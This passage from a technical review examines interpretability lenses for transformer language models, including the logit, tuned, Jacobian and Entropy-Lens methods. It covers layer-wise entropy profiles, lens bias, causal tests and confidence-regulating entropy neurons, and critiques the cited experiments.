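In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar in design to GPT-3, and got little useful information. An extended version, which passes the intermediate hidden state through the model's last layer before the final normalisation and the LM head, helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the extended logit lens gives no interpretable top tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

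The logit lens fails differently in BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token is often the input token, which the model has just read, instead of a plausible next one. At many layers of the smallest BLOOM model, the lens gives the input token a very high probability, so the entropy is low. A researcher who plotted only the entropies could easily mistake the low values in the early layers for confidence about the next token.

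Both the logit lens and the tuned lens assume that a model normalises the input of each block but not the running sum. Most current models work this way. The equations above do not hold for a model that normalises the sum after each block, which is why Belrose and colleagues left OPT-350M out of their perplexity comparisons.

### Measuring the bias

Even a plausible reading can systematically favour some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measure this bias by averaging the intermediate and output distributions separately over all positions in a large body of text, then taking the KL divergence from the average output distribution to the average intermediate one. They call the lens unbiased if the two averages are identical.

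For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias is around 4 to 5 bits (2.8 to 3.5 nats) in most layers, even with the extended logit lens. By comparison, the final output of Pythia 160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to Pythia 12B. Averaging distributions can reduce the KL divergence between them but never increase it, so the average error per position is at least as large as the bias.

Belrose and colleagues also apply the principle that an observer should not be able to predict which way a rational agent's beliefs will change. With a biased lens, an observer who knows which tokens it underrates can predict that their probability will rise by the last layer, and could make money by betting on them. They conclude that a series of logit-lens distributions does not record a belief changing in response to evidence.

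A lens can have zero bias or the correct entropy and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model has only two tokens, A and B, and receives two equally common contexts. The table compares the model's output with the outputs of two lenses that ignore the context.

| | Output | Lens that always favours A | Lens that always gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A in context 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
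| Probability of A in context 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bias (nats) | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Average KL from the output (nats) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Average entropy (nats) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The lens that always favours A has exactly the same entropy as the output in both contexts, even though in the second it gives most of the probability to the wrong token. The lens that always gives the average is unbiased, but its prediction contains no information about the context and has twice the output's entropy.

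### Outlier dimensions and drift

Hidden states often have a few entries that vary far more than the rest, and these outlier dimensions differ across layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from that layer on.

Outliers can affect the entropy through the normalisation. Take a vector with 1,000 entries of size 1. Its root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm leaves it unchanged apart from applying the gains. Adding two entries of size 100 raises the root mean square to 4.6, so RMSNorm divides the original entries by 4.6. Their contribution to the logits shrinks by the same factor, as it would at a temperature of 4.6. If later layers remove the outliers before the output, the logit lens overstates the entropy for a reason unrelated to the model's uncertainty about the next token.

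To find changes that outliers could not explain, Belrose and colleagues also compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of entries varies together. With the outliers removed, the similarity between matrices declined smoothly as the layers got further apart, a pattern they call representation drift. The covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, so the LM head receives vectors whose statistics differ even from those of the layers just before the final one.

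### From a learned offset to the tuned lens

The derivation of the tuned lens starts with the missing updates. If the later layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, setting it to zero gives the LM head an input unlike anything it received in training. Belrose and colleagues therefore replace the zero with a learned constant vector b for each layer:

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

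If the later layers added the same vector in every context, this correction would be perfect. But an offset can't correct for drift, because it shifts every hidden state by the same amount and leaves their covariance unchanged. The next step is a learned matrix A for each layer, which can rotate the vector, shrink outlier dimensions and mix entries:

q(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

This is the tuned lens, which could completely undo the rotations in nostalgebraist's thought experiment. Training leaves the final normalisation and the LM head unchanged and adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL(p‖q(ℓ)), where p is the model's output distribution.

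The map is trained to match the model's output rather than the true next token because training on the true next token could teach the map facts about language that the model itself had not learned. Those facts would then appear to come from the hidden state. Keeping the original LM head also makes the map much smaller. For the largest GPT-2, A has about 2.6 million entries per layer, whereas a new LM head for each layer would need 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues tried training new heads, the heads needed more steps and larger batches and often ended with worse predictions.

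### Training and results

Belrose and colleagues trained the maps on text held out from the model's training data where they could get it, cut into pieces of 2,048 tokens. Each map started as the identity, so the tuned lens began as the logit lens. They used stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a weight decay of 0.001 and gradients clipped to a norm of 1. The learning rate started at 1.0, or 0.25 if they kept the model's last layer in the readout, and fell linearly until the end of training. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of maps took less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the same recipe and hyperparameters.

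On 16.4 million tokens of separate text, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, in every model family tested. Its readings varied less between independently trained models. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did better both with and without the model's last layer in the readout, so the learned map and the 2021 extension correct partly different faults. A single affine map per layer, fitted in under an hour, removed most of the bias. This is more informative than the fact that the tuned lens improved on the logit lens, which was expected because training started at the logit lens and could hardly have made it worse.

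A map trained for one layer also works at others, though it raises the average surprisal. In Pythia 12B, this increase was small for neighbouring layers and larger for layers whose covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Maps trained on layers with the outlier dimensions did worse on layers without them than maps transferred in the opposite direction.

Belrose and colleagues then copied the maps from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a set of conversations, the copied maps did as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself. On general text, they raised the KL divergence from the output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning barely changes the representations. But a token is around four bytes of English text, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, and an entropy from a copied map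 could be noticeably wrong in the worst layers.

The tuned lens was also more useful than the logit lens in a test of which questions are difficult for a model. Belrose and colleagues defined prediction depth as the layer after which the top token no longer changes. For each question, they compared this depth with the point in training when Pythia 12B's answer became fixed. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks and higher than with the logit lens on eight. On one task about duplicate questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Prediction depth is a weaker indicator of whether an answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to settle later, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

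Converting hidden states to token probabilities is not always worthwhile. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues tried to use the probabilities of the possible answers at every layer to detect prompts with an added instruction to print a wrong answer. On yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset, one detector had an AUROC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. A simpler method, which measures how unusual a middle layer's hidden state is without decoding it, also scored 1.00 on BoolQ and on five of the eight other tasks.

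### Causal tests

A lens could predict the model's output well by relying on features that correlate with that output but play no part in the model's computation. Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction to test for this.

The influence of a direction in the hidden state is the average KL divergence from the lens's original distribution to its distribution after that direction is erased. Erasing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset. Setting the component to zero instead could cause damage even if it held no information about the text, because the network may depend on a large constant value there. An optimiser finds the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

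The next step is to erase each of these directions in the model and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The reverse did occur, as erasing even the least important directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

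A second test measures how similarly the lens and the model respond to changes in the hidden state. One token at a time, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. They recorded how much each log-probability changed in the lens's distribution and in the model's output, then computed the cosine similarity of the two sets of changes, giving more weight to probable tokens. In Pythia 160M, the similarity rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

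### Does the tuned lens credit a layer with later work?

A hidden state can contain the information needed for an answer before the model has computed the answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. A middle layer might represent Tchaikovsky, and later layers might turn this into "Russian". If hidden states that represent Tchaikovsky often led to "Russian" in the lens's training text, the tuned lens can learn the connection and rank "Russian" first at the middle layer. The entropy would fall there too, several layers before the model had computed the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, therefore warns that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps.

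Such a map can predict only some of what later layers will do, because it receives a single hidden state, cannot fetch information from other positions, and has no non-linear step of its own before the normalisation. Its readings can also differ from the output. When Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models prompts with incorrectly labelled examples, the readings from an early layer were more accurate than the final answer. A lens that only projected the output back onto earlier layers would have made the same mistakes.

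The causal tests do not resolve the objection, because they measure the model's response only after all the later layers have run. In the *Swan Lake* example, erasing the Tchaikovsky direction would move both the lens's prediction and the model's answer away from "Russian". The two tests would give good results whether the model had already produced "Russian" at that layer or was still several layers away from it. They are still good evidence that the lens relies on information that the model uses.

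### The Jacobian lens

More direct evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who worked with Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens replaces the trained map with a measured one. They calculate how a small change in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final hidden state at that position and every later one. To a first approximation the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get J(ℓ), and compute

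q(ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

| Lens | Vector that enters the final normalisation | Source of the map | What the readout estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h(ℓ) | None | The output if all later layers were deleted |
| Tuned lens | A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) | Training to match the output | The output, predicted from this layer |
| Jacobian lens | J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) | Average derivatives | Tokens that the hidden state makes more likely, now or later |

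Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on every type of prompt. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two types. In both, the next token was a period or a line break, so a lens that reports the next token would be unlikely to show the concept. They also removed each lens's direction for the concept from the hidden state. On questions with several reasoning steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. These results support the objection to the tuned lens, at least for these prompts. Barez and colleagues cite the same paper for their claim that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps, so their survey is not independent confirmation.

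The ranking changes when the goal is to predict the output. Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's predictions with the model's output distribution, using KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy. The tuned lens predicted the output best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. They regard the Jacobian lens's poor predictions as a strength, because they did not design it to anticipate the next token.

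For the same reason, the Jacobian lens is a poor tool for measuring next-token uncertainty. The entropy of its softmax mixes tokens the model might produce immediately with others it might produce much later. That entropy could be high because the hidden state promotes several concepts at once, even though the next token is almost certainly a comma. The formula also has no offset, so it omits whatever constant vector the later layers add. This omission matters more for entropy, which depends on exact probabilities, than for comparing one context with another.

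### What the offset does in early layers

Gurnee and colleagues made another finding that affects entropy more directly. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity. When they removed the offset, the KL divergence between the tuned lens's and logit lens's distributions fell almost to zero. The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore came from the offset, a vector that is the same for every input, and they conclude that the lens does not use the input there.

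That conclusion is slightly too strong. With an identity matrix, the lens still passes h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) to the LM head, and h(ℓ) depends on the input. The readings would be nearly independent of the input only if the offset were so large that the hidden state barely affected them. Measuring how much the distribution varies between positions would test this. Training also usually starts with the matrix at the identity, so a matrix that is still the identity at the end may partly reflect a short training run. An identity matrix does show that the improvement over the logit lens came from the offset, which doesn't depend on the context.

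This may explain a disagreement between the lenses in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025). In early layers, common tokens dominate the tuned lens's top predictions, while most of the logit lens's top predictions are tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper attributes the difference to the logit lens's inability to decode early layers, but also considers whether training the maps introduced the common tokens. An offset trained on KL would introduce them, because a lens with no information about the context minimizes average KL by predicting the average output distribution, in which common tokens have most of the probability.

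The entropy of such a lens follows from the identity behind the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p̄ is the average output distribution, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p‖p̄)

The lens that always gives the average in the two-context table is an example, since 0.69 = 0.33 + 0.37 apart from rounding. High entropy in an early tuned-lens reading can therefore mean that the lens did not distinguish this context from any other. The model may still have plenty of relevant information at that layer in a form that an affine map cannot convert.

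The same equation holds for any lens that is calibrated against the output, with q in place of p̄ and the average entropy of q on the left. A lens is calibrated if, across all the positions where it gives a particular distribution, the output distributions average to that distribution. Its average entropy then exceeds the output's by its average KL. Training pushes the tuned lens towards calibration, so its average entropy should approach the output's from above as the KL falls. The logit lens has no such training, and its entropy can be low where its predictions are poor, as in BLOOM's early layers.

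### Checks on newer models

Most of the evidence against the logit lens comes from models released between 2019 and 2023. Chlenski and colleagues tested it on four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 yes/no questions from BoolQ. In every model, the median KL divergence from the output to the logit-lens distribution fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. Newer training methods have evidently not made the logit lens a good estimate of the output at earlier layers.

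Even when the KL divergence is only 0.1 nats, the lens's entropy can be far off. Suppose the output distribution assigns one token a probability of 1, and the lens assigns it 0.905 and spreads the rest evenly over 100,000 other tokens. The KL divergence is then 0.1 nats, but the lens's entropy is 1.4 nats instead of zero.

Chlenski and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on separate BoolQ questions and repeated part of their analysis with 100 held-out prompts. The choice of lens made no significant difference to their results. They call the check exploratory because it used a single random seed, few layers and a different amount of training for each model. The check also provides little evidence about entropy. They measured agreement between models by the squared correlation of either the difference between two logits or the change in that difference when they deleted a sentence from the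 prompt. Multiplying all of one model's logits by a constant would change every entropy but would not affect these correlations.

The tuned lens can also fail to help when its training target is unsuitable. *LatentLens* (2026) trained maps for four language models connected to image encoders, using only image positions. The tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens on one of the four models and lower on the other three. Developers usually don't train such models to predict the next token at image positions, so the output distribution there may be a poor guide to what the hidden state contains.

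## Entropy across the layers: the Entropy-Lens experiments

An entropy profile lists the logit entropy at every layer for one token position. It reduces the intermediate distributions, each covering the whole vocabulary, to a few dozen numbers. Ali and colleagues compute these profiles with the logit lens and call the method Entropy-Lens. In the title of their first version, from 2025, they described a profile as the "information signature" of a transformer's computation. In their February 2026 revision, they make the stronger claim that profiles uncover a model's decision strategies. Their experiments provide fairly good evidence that profiles are distinctive, but much weaker evidence that they uncover decision strategies.

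### Building a profile

Each generated token has a list of entropies, one per layer. Ali and colleagues either average these lists over all the generated tokens or join them end to end. For a 28-layer model that generates 32 tokens, averaging gives 28 numbers and joining gives 896. The average is easier to plot, but it hides variation between tokens. A layer whose entropy is 1 nat for every token has the same average as one whose entropy alternates between 0 and 2 nats.

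The paper's main equation omits the final normalisation, but the short GPT-2 program in its appendix applies it before the LM head. *TriLens* (2026), which uses layer entropies to detect wrong answers, includes the normalisation in its formula, and this is the version to follow.

The program has three faults that matter to anyone who copies it. First, Hugging Face's GPT-2 code has already normalised the last hidden state in its list, so the program normalises that state twice, and the last value in the profile does not match the entropy of the model's real output. Second, the program returns profiles for every position in the prompt, although only the last position predicts a generated token. Third, it adds 10⁻¹⁵ to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This works in 32-bit numbers, but in float16 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to zero, so any probability that also rounds to zero makes the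 entropy undefined. Ali and colleagues ran their models in float16, partly with another library, TransformerLens, so these faults in the short program do not necessarily affect their published figures.

### Profiles of twelve models

Ali and colleagues compared 12 models of different families and sizes. Because the models had different numbers of layers, they used linear interpolation to rescale every entropy profile to the same length, so that layer 8 of a 16-layer model lines up with layer 14 of a 28-layer one. After rescaling, the average profiles of models in the same family had similar shapes. In GPT models, entropy started high and fell with depth. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a high plateau and fell only towards the end.

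A simple classifier could also identify a model's family and size from its entropy profile. It gave each profile the most common label among the three most similar profiles in its training data. Sizes were grouped into four classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 5 billion. The classifier's macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was 98.0% for family and 96.3% for size.

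These scores do not show that an unfamiliar model would resemble its family. Ali and colleagues split the data randomly into two halves, so profiles from the same model were probably in both. A classifier that had learned to recognise each of the 12 models could therefore classify both family and size correctly. The high score for size fits this explanation, since the profiles are supposed to group by family, not size. A better test would be to train the classifier without any profiles from one model, then use it to classify that model.

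The low start may not apply to all Llama models either. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama 2 by Wendler and colleagues for the finding that entropy is high in early layers and drops sharply later. An appendix to the Entropy-Lens paper likewise likens image models that start at high entropy to GPTs "or larger LLaMa models". The difference could come from the model generation, the vocabulary or the code. Until someone compares several generations with the same code, it is better to treat the low start as a property of the particular Llama models tested.

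Within a single model, the type of input can change the entropy profile as much as a change of model family does. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examined a 12-layer GPT-2 fine-tuned to reason either in words or with Coconut, a method that feeds hidden states back into the model in place of words. At positions with words, entropy was high in the early layers and fell by layers 8 and 9. At positions with hidden states as input, it was low at every layer.

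*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses a different kind of entropy, called matrix entropy, which measures how evenly a set of hidden states spreads over the available directions and does not involve the LM head. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, matrix entropy is high at the first layer, drops sharply and then rises to a peak around layer 27. High matrix entropy at the start is compatible with low logit entropy there, because a varied set of hidden states can still produce a sharp token distribution at each position.

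### Profiles of different tasks

Ali and colleagues next tested whether profiles depend on the task. They gave six models short stories from the TinyStories dataset and asked them to continue the story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. Each task had 800 prompts and two phrasings. In some prompts the instruction came after the story, and in others the story's words were shuffled. A nearest-neighbour classifier distinguished the three tasks with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the model.

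The scrambled stories make it unlikely that the classifier relied on the stories' wording. But the models' answers differ between tasks, since a word count is short and mostly numerical while a continuation is ordinary prose. The profiles come from these answers, so they may differ because the text differs, and not because the models process it differently. Feeding the same answer into the model after each of the three instructions would separate these explanations.

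The appendix does show that earlier layers contain information missing from the last. In a version of the test with sampled text, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it gave these results:

| Layers available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.68 |
| Middle only | 0.79 |
| Last only | 0.77 |
| First, middle and last | 0.86 |
| All | 0.90 |

In the main experiment, where the model always chose the most probable token, the same model's AUROC was 0.98. The difference between these two versions of the test is larger than the gain from using all layers instead of three.

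The classifier recognised output format similarly easily. Two models wrote poems, scientific pieces and chat logs on 150 topics, and the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. Replacing Shannon entropy with Rényi entropy of order 0.5 or 5 made little difference, but at orders below about 0.2 or above 20, profiles became nearly identical to one another. Telling right answers from wrong ones was much harder, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.74 on multiple-choice questions.

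### Expansion and pruning

Ali and colleagues interpret the shape of a profile through the change in entropy at each layer:

ΔH(ℓ) = H(ℓ) − H(ℓ−1)

Entropy-Lens calls a rise in entropy "expansion", because the layer seems to add candidates for the next token, and a fall "pruning", because the layer seems to remove them. On this reading, the early layers of a Llama model add candidates to a small set, and later layers remove some, whereas a GPT model starts with many candidates and mainly removes them.

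To support the interpretation, Entropy-Lens compares changes in entropy with changes in the number of candidate tokens. The Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree, were between 0.74 and 0.88. One illustration in the paper follows a model layer by layer as it answers whether Claude Shannon was born in an even or an odd year.

One would expect a high correlation from the definitions, because both quantities describe the spread of the same intermediate distribution. They would rise and fall together even if that distribution were unrelated to the model's prediction. In the four-token example, where the original logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, halving the logits raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.25 nats and the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability from three to four. Both measures would indicate an expansion, although the ranking is unchanged and no token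 has gained support relative to the ones below it. In a real model, a few outlier entries in the hidden state could have the same effect by increasing the divisor in the final normalisation.

The two quantities can also move in opposite directions, because a long tail of improbable tokens raises the entropy without adding likely candidates. If one token has probability 0.91 and 10,000 others share the rest equally, that token alone covers 90% and the entropy is 1.13 nats. A distribution split equally among three tokens needs all three to cover 90%, but its entropy is only 1.10 nats. The abstract of the revised paper accordingly calls entropy differences a "proxy" for expansion and pruning.

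The correlation does not establish whether the intermediate distribution reflects anything the model uses to make its prediction. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the logit lens as showing what information is present in a hidden state, not what the model uses. Low entropy in an early Llama layer could therefore mean that the model has a few good candidates, or that the lens puts most of the probability on an irrelevant token. The logit lens does the latter in BLOOM's early layers, where it often returns the input token. If the same happens in Llama, the rise in entropy would reflect a falling probability for the input token rather than a growing number of plausible next tokens.

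There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the early Llama readings are beliefs about the output. If they were, and if each layer kept the previous layer's information and updated rationally, each belief would be the average of the beliefs that could follow it. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, so entropy could not rise on average from one layer to the next.

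The entropy could still rise in individual cases. Suppose an observer gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B the rest, for an entropy of 0.50 nats. New evidence raises A to 0.9 in three cases out of four and lowers it to 0.5 in the fourth. The entropy rises to 0.69 nats in the fourth case, but the average over all four falls to 0.42 nats. Llama's average profile rises over several layers, so it cannot be a series of rational beliefs like these. A transformer need not update rationally and might really add candidates, but then the low entropy at the start would be unjustified confidence. The bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens is a simpler explanation for that low entropy.

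### The layer-skipping experiment

An intervention can provide better evidence than a correlation. Ali and colleagues tested each model on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, with one worked example before each question. They took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest probability as the model's answer. For every question, they found the layers where entropy rose most and those where it fell most. They then skipped one group or the other by setting the layers' updates to the residual stream to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from skipping random layers. They skipped between 10% and 50% of the layers.

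Skipping just the layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance in both Llama models, a 3-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one. In three of the four Gemma 2 models, skipping expansion layers also reduced accuracy more than skipping pruning layers. The reverse was true for Gemma-2-2B-it. Ali and colleagues conclude that expansion is typically more critical than pruning.

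The Llama result has another possible explanation. Llama profiles start low and then rise, so the layer with the largest rise is probably near the beginning. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, had already shown, without measuring entropy, that some early parts of such models are indispensable. They treated each attention and feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B as a separate unit. On six question-answering datasets, they estimated each unit's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to accuracy when various other units are missing.

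The three most important units accounted for 29% to 38% of the total in each model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, these were the attention and feed-forward blocks of the first layer and the feed-forward block of the second. Zhang and colleagues then removed units one at a time. Removing one of these three could reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, while removing almost any other had little effect. They suggest that later layers build on the output of these early blocks. Belrose and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia 6.9B, where only removing the first layer did serious damage.

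If the same holds for the smaller Llama models, skipping the layer with the largest rise in entropy would ruin the answers simply because it is one of the first layers. The rise could be a side effect of that layer's work, or an artefact of the lens. Random skipping does not control for this, because the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and a randomly chosen layer is one of the first two only one time in eight. The average accuracy would stay close to normal even if those two layers were the only important ones.

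Ali and colleagues skipped layers at random, reasonably aiming to avoid the biases of removing them in a fixed order, but the experiment also needs a control for depth. One option is to remove each layer separately, record the loss of accuracy, and check whether ΔH predicts that loss among layers at similar depths. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that a popular measure of a layer's importance, the similarity between its input and output, is a poor guide to the accuracy lost by removing it, which is a reason to test ΔH directly.

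Neither size nor instruction tuning easily explains the Gemma exception, because the base version of the same 2-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model both depend more on expansion. Ali and colleagues leave the cause open. A list of the skipped layers would help, because the reversal would be less puzzling if the largest entropy drops in Gemma-2-2B-it were in early layers. The results for large shares of skipped layers are the hardest to interpret, since a model missing half its layers is running under very different conditions from those it was trained in.

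### Residual cross-entropy

Entropy does not depend on which token is the likely one, so researchers need a second measurement to tell a sharp correct prediction from a sharp wrong one. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, measure the surprisal of a chosen token y in each layer's distribution:

C(ℓ) = −log q(ℓ)(y)

They call this residual cross-entropy. The token can be the model's final choice or, if known, the correct token. Unlike an entropy profile, the curve shows whether the readings are moving towards that token.

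Brothers and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, to complete 330 English idioms that were each missing their last word, using a single word. They applied the logit lens to the last position after every layer. The median cross-entropy to the correct word fell at almost every layer, even for idioms that the model got wrong. For those it got right, most of the drop came between layers 20 and 38. These results match the gradual refinement that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia.

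Early readings may have little to do with the final answer. After "business as", the top token is "well" at 21 of the first 22 layers before it settles on "usual". After "every cloud has a silver", the readings include "ware" and "fish", and "lining" appears only at layer 23. After "pie in the", "sky" becomes the top token at layer 38. The model's final probability for the right word is above 0.99 in all three examples. The early readings look like common continuations of the last word or two. If their entropy were low, the lens would be assigning high probability to a continuation such as "as well", not to the model's final answer.

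When an early layer has low entropy, its cross-entropy to the final token shows whether the lens already favors that token (low cross-entropy) or puts most of its probability elsewhere (high cross-entropy). Applying this test to the Llama models would show which case explains their low entropy in the early layers. This would not be difficult, since *LLM Microscope* (2025) already computes both quantities at every layer, with the logit lens and with the tuned lens.

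Brothers and colleagues also used the final layer's value to separate right from wrong completions, with an AUROC of 0.92. The value averaged 0.43 nats for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, and most answers above 1.5 nats were wrong. At the final layer, the cross-entropy to the model's own top token is −log of the top probability, so a threshold of 1.5 nats is equivalent to a top probability of 0.22. The AUROC therefore reflects ordinary output confidence and does not show that the earlier layers add anything.

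The separation is probably better on this dataset than it would be on others. Some prompts consist of one common word, so the model has little chance of guessing the intended idiom. Given only "never", it correctly answered "mind" with a probability of about 0.03. The score thus mixes uncertainty from open-ended prompts with uncertainty from gaps in the model's knowledge, and Brothers and colleagues say that it cannot separate the two. They also acknowledge that it would miss confident errors, and describe the study as preliminary because it covers one model and one dataset.

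The experiments use the model's top token as the target instead of its full output distribution because the KL divergence from the output to the last layer's distribution is zero for every prompt, however uncertain the model is. The cross-entropy to the top token stays high at the last layer when the output is spread out. KL is therefore better for measuring how far an early layer's distribution is from the output, while residual cross-entropy combines that distance with the output's own uncertainty.

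### Entropy and prediction errors in GPT-2

In *Probing Information Distribution in Transformer Architectures through Entropy Analysis*, Buonanno, Rivetti and colleagues (2025) built on the first version of Entropy-Lens and also counted prediction errors. They took 4,626 English sentences, cut each to 40 tokens, and ran them through the small, medium and XL versions of GPT-2. At every layer and position, they computed the entropy and checked whether the top token was the actual next token.

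Both the average entropy and the error rate fell at later positions in a sentence, as expected when a model has more context. Across the layers, the error rate fell steadily to the end, but in the medium and XL models the entropy fell through most of the network and then rose in the final one or two layers. Accuracy can therefore improve while entropy rises, even within a single model. In the small model, the entropies also became more spread out at the last layer. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be assigning probability to a broader set of plausible tokens.

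Their formula multiplies the hidden state directly by the LM head, with no final normalisation, which could account for part of the decline in entropy across the layers. Hidden states in GPT-2 tend to get longer with depth, and without normalisation that growth enlarges the logits and lowers the entropy. If the code also took its hidden states from Hugging Face's list, only the last one would be normalised, and the entropy could jump at that layer. That mismatch could not explain a rise that begins one layer earlier. The code may also have included the normalisation even though the formula does not. Repeating the measurement with the normalisation applied once at every layer would show whether the pattern depends on leaving it out.

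In the early layers of the larger GPT-2 models, the lens produces high-entropy predictions that are usually wrong, so its uncertainty is consistent with its accuracy. There is no such error count for Llama, where entropy starts low. Low entropy would not reflect well-founded confidence if the top token in those layers were nearly always wrong. If the top token were usually right, the model would have computed the next token within a few layers, and the high-entropy plateau that follows would be much harder to explain.

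## How the last layers change confidence without changing the top token

A network can change its confidence late in the computation while its top token stays the same. Buonanno and colleagues saw a sign of this in GPT-2, where entropy rose in the last layer or two while the error rate was still falling. Multiplying every logit by the same number between 0 and 1 raises the entropy without changing the ranking, and the network can do this through the final normalisation. Researchers have traced part of the effect to a few neurons in the last layer, and have also found a broader drop in overconfidence across the last several layers. A logit-lens reading taken just below the final layer misses some of these changes.

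### Neurons with long output vectors and little effect on the logits

A feed-forward block contains several thousand neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and an activation, a number that depends on the current text. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the results to the residual stream. Only the final normalisation and the LM head come after the last layer's block, so one would expect a neuron with a long output vector to have a large effect on the logits.

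Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some last-layer neurons in GPT-2 have long output vectors but hardly affect the logits directly. A group led by Wes Gurnee rediscovered them in 2024 and named them entropy neurons, because raising their activations changed the output's entropy more than raising other neurons' activations did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out how they operate in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). Weight decay should shrink a long output vector that has no function, so these neurons probably had a useful effect that was mostly indirect.

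To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues compared each output vector w with the LM head's row for every token:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens v of cos(W(v), w)

A low variance means that the neuron changes all the logits by roughly the same amount, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. In GPT-2 Small, six last-layer neurons were selected because they combined a low variance with a long output vector.

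They then used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in the hidden state by how strongly each one affects the LM head's output. GPT-2 Small has hidden states of 768 numbers and a far larger vocabulary, so all 768 directions could affect the output, but the effect falls to almost zero after about the 755th. The six neurons write almost entirely into the remaining dozen or so directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B and several other models.

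The number of ignored directions may depend on the training method. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, which randomly sets some entries to zero during training. The version trained with dropout had a weaker response in its last ten or so directions.

### How an ignored component raises the entropy

Although the LM head ignores these directions, they still count towards the final normalisation's divisor, as outlier dimensions do. Suppose a hidden state h gives logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A neuron adds a vector n at right angles to h, in a direction that the LM head ignores. If n is 1.73 times as long as h, the sum is twice as long as h, since √(1 + 1.73²) = 2. The normalisation then divides by twice as much, and n itself contributes nothing to the logits:

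W · Norm(h + n) = ½ · W · Norm(h) = (1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)

The entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.25 nats and the ranking stays the same. Shorter vectors have a smaller effect:

| Length of n relative to h | Length of h + n relative to h | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
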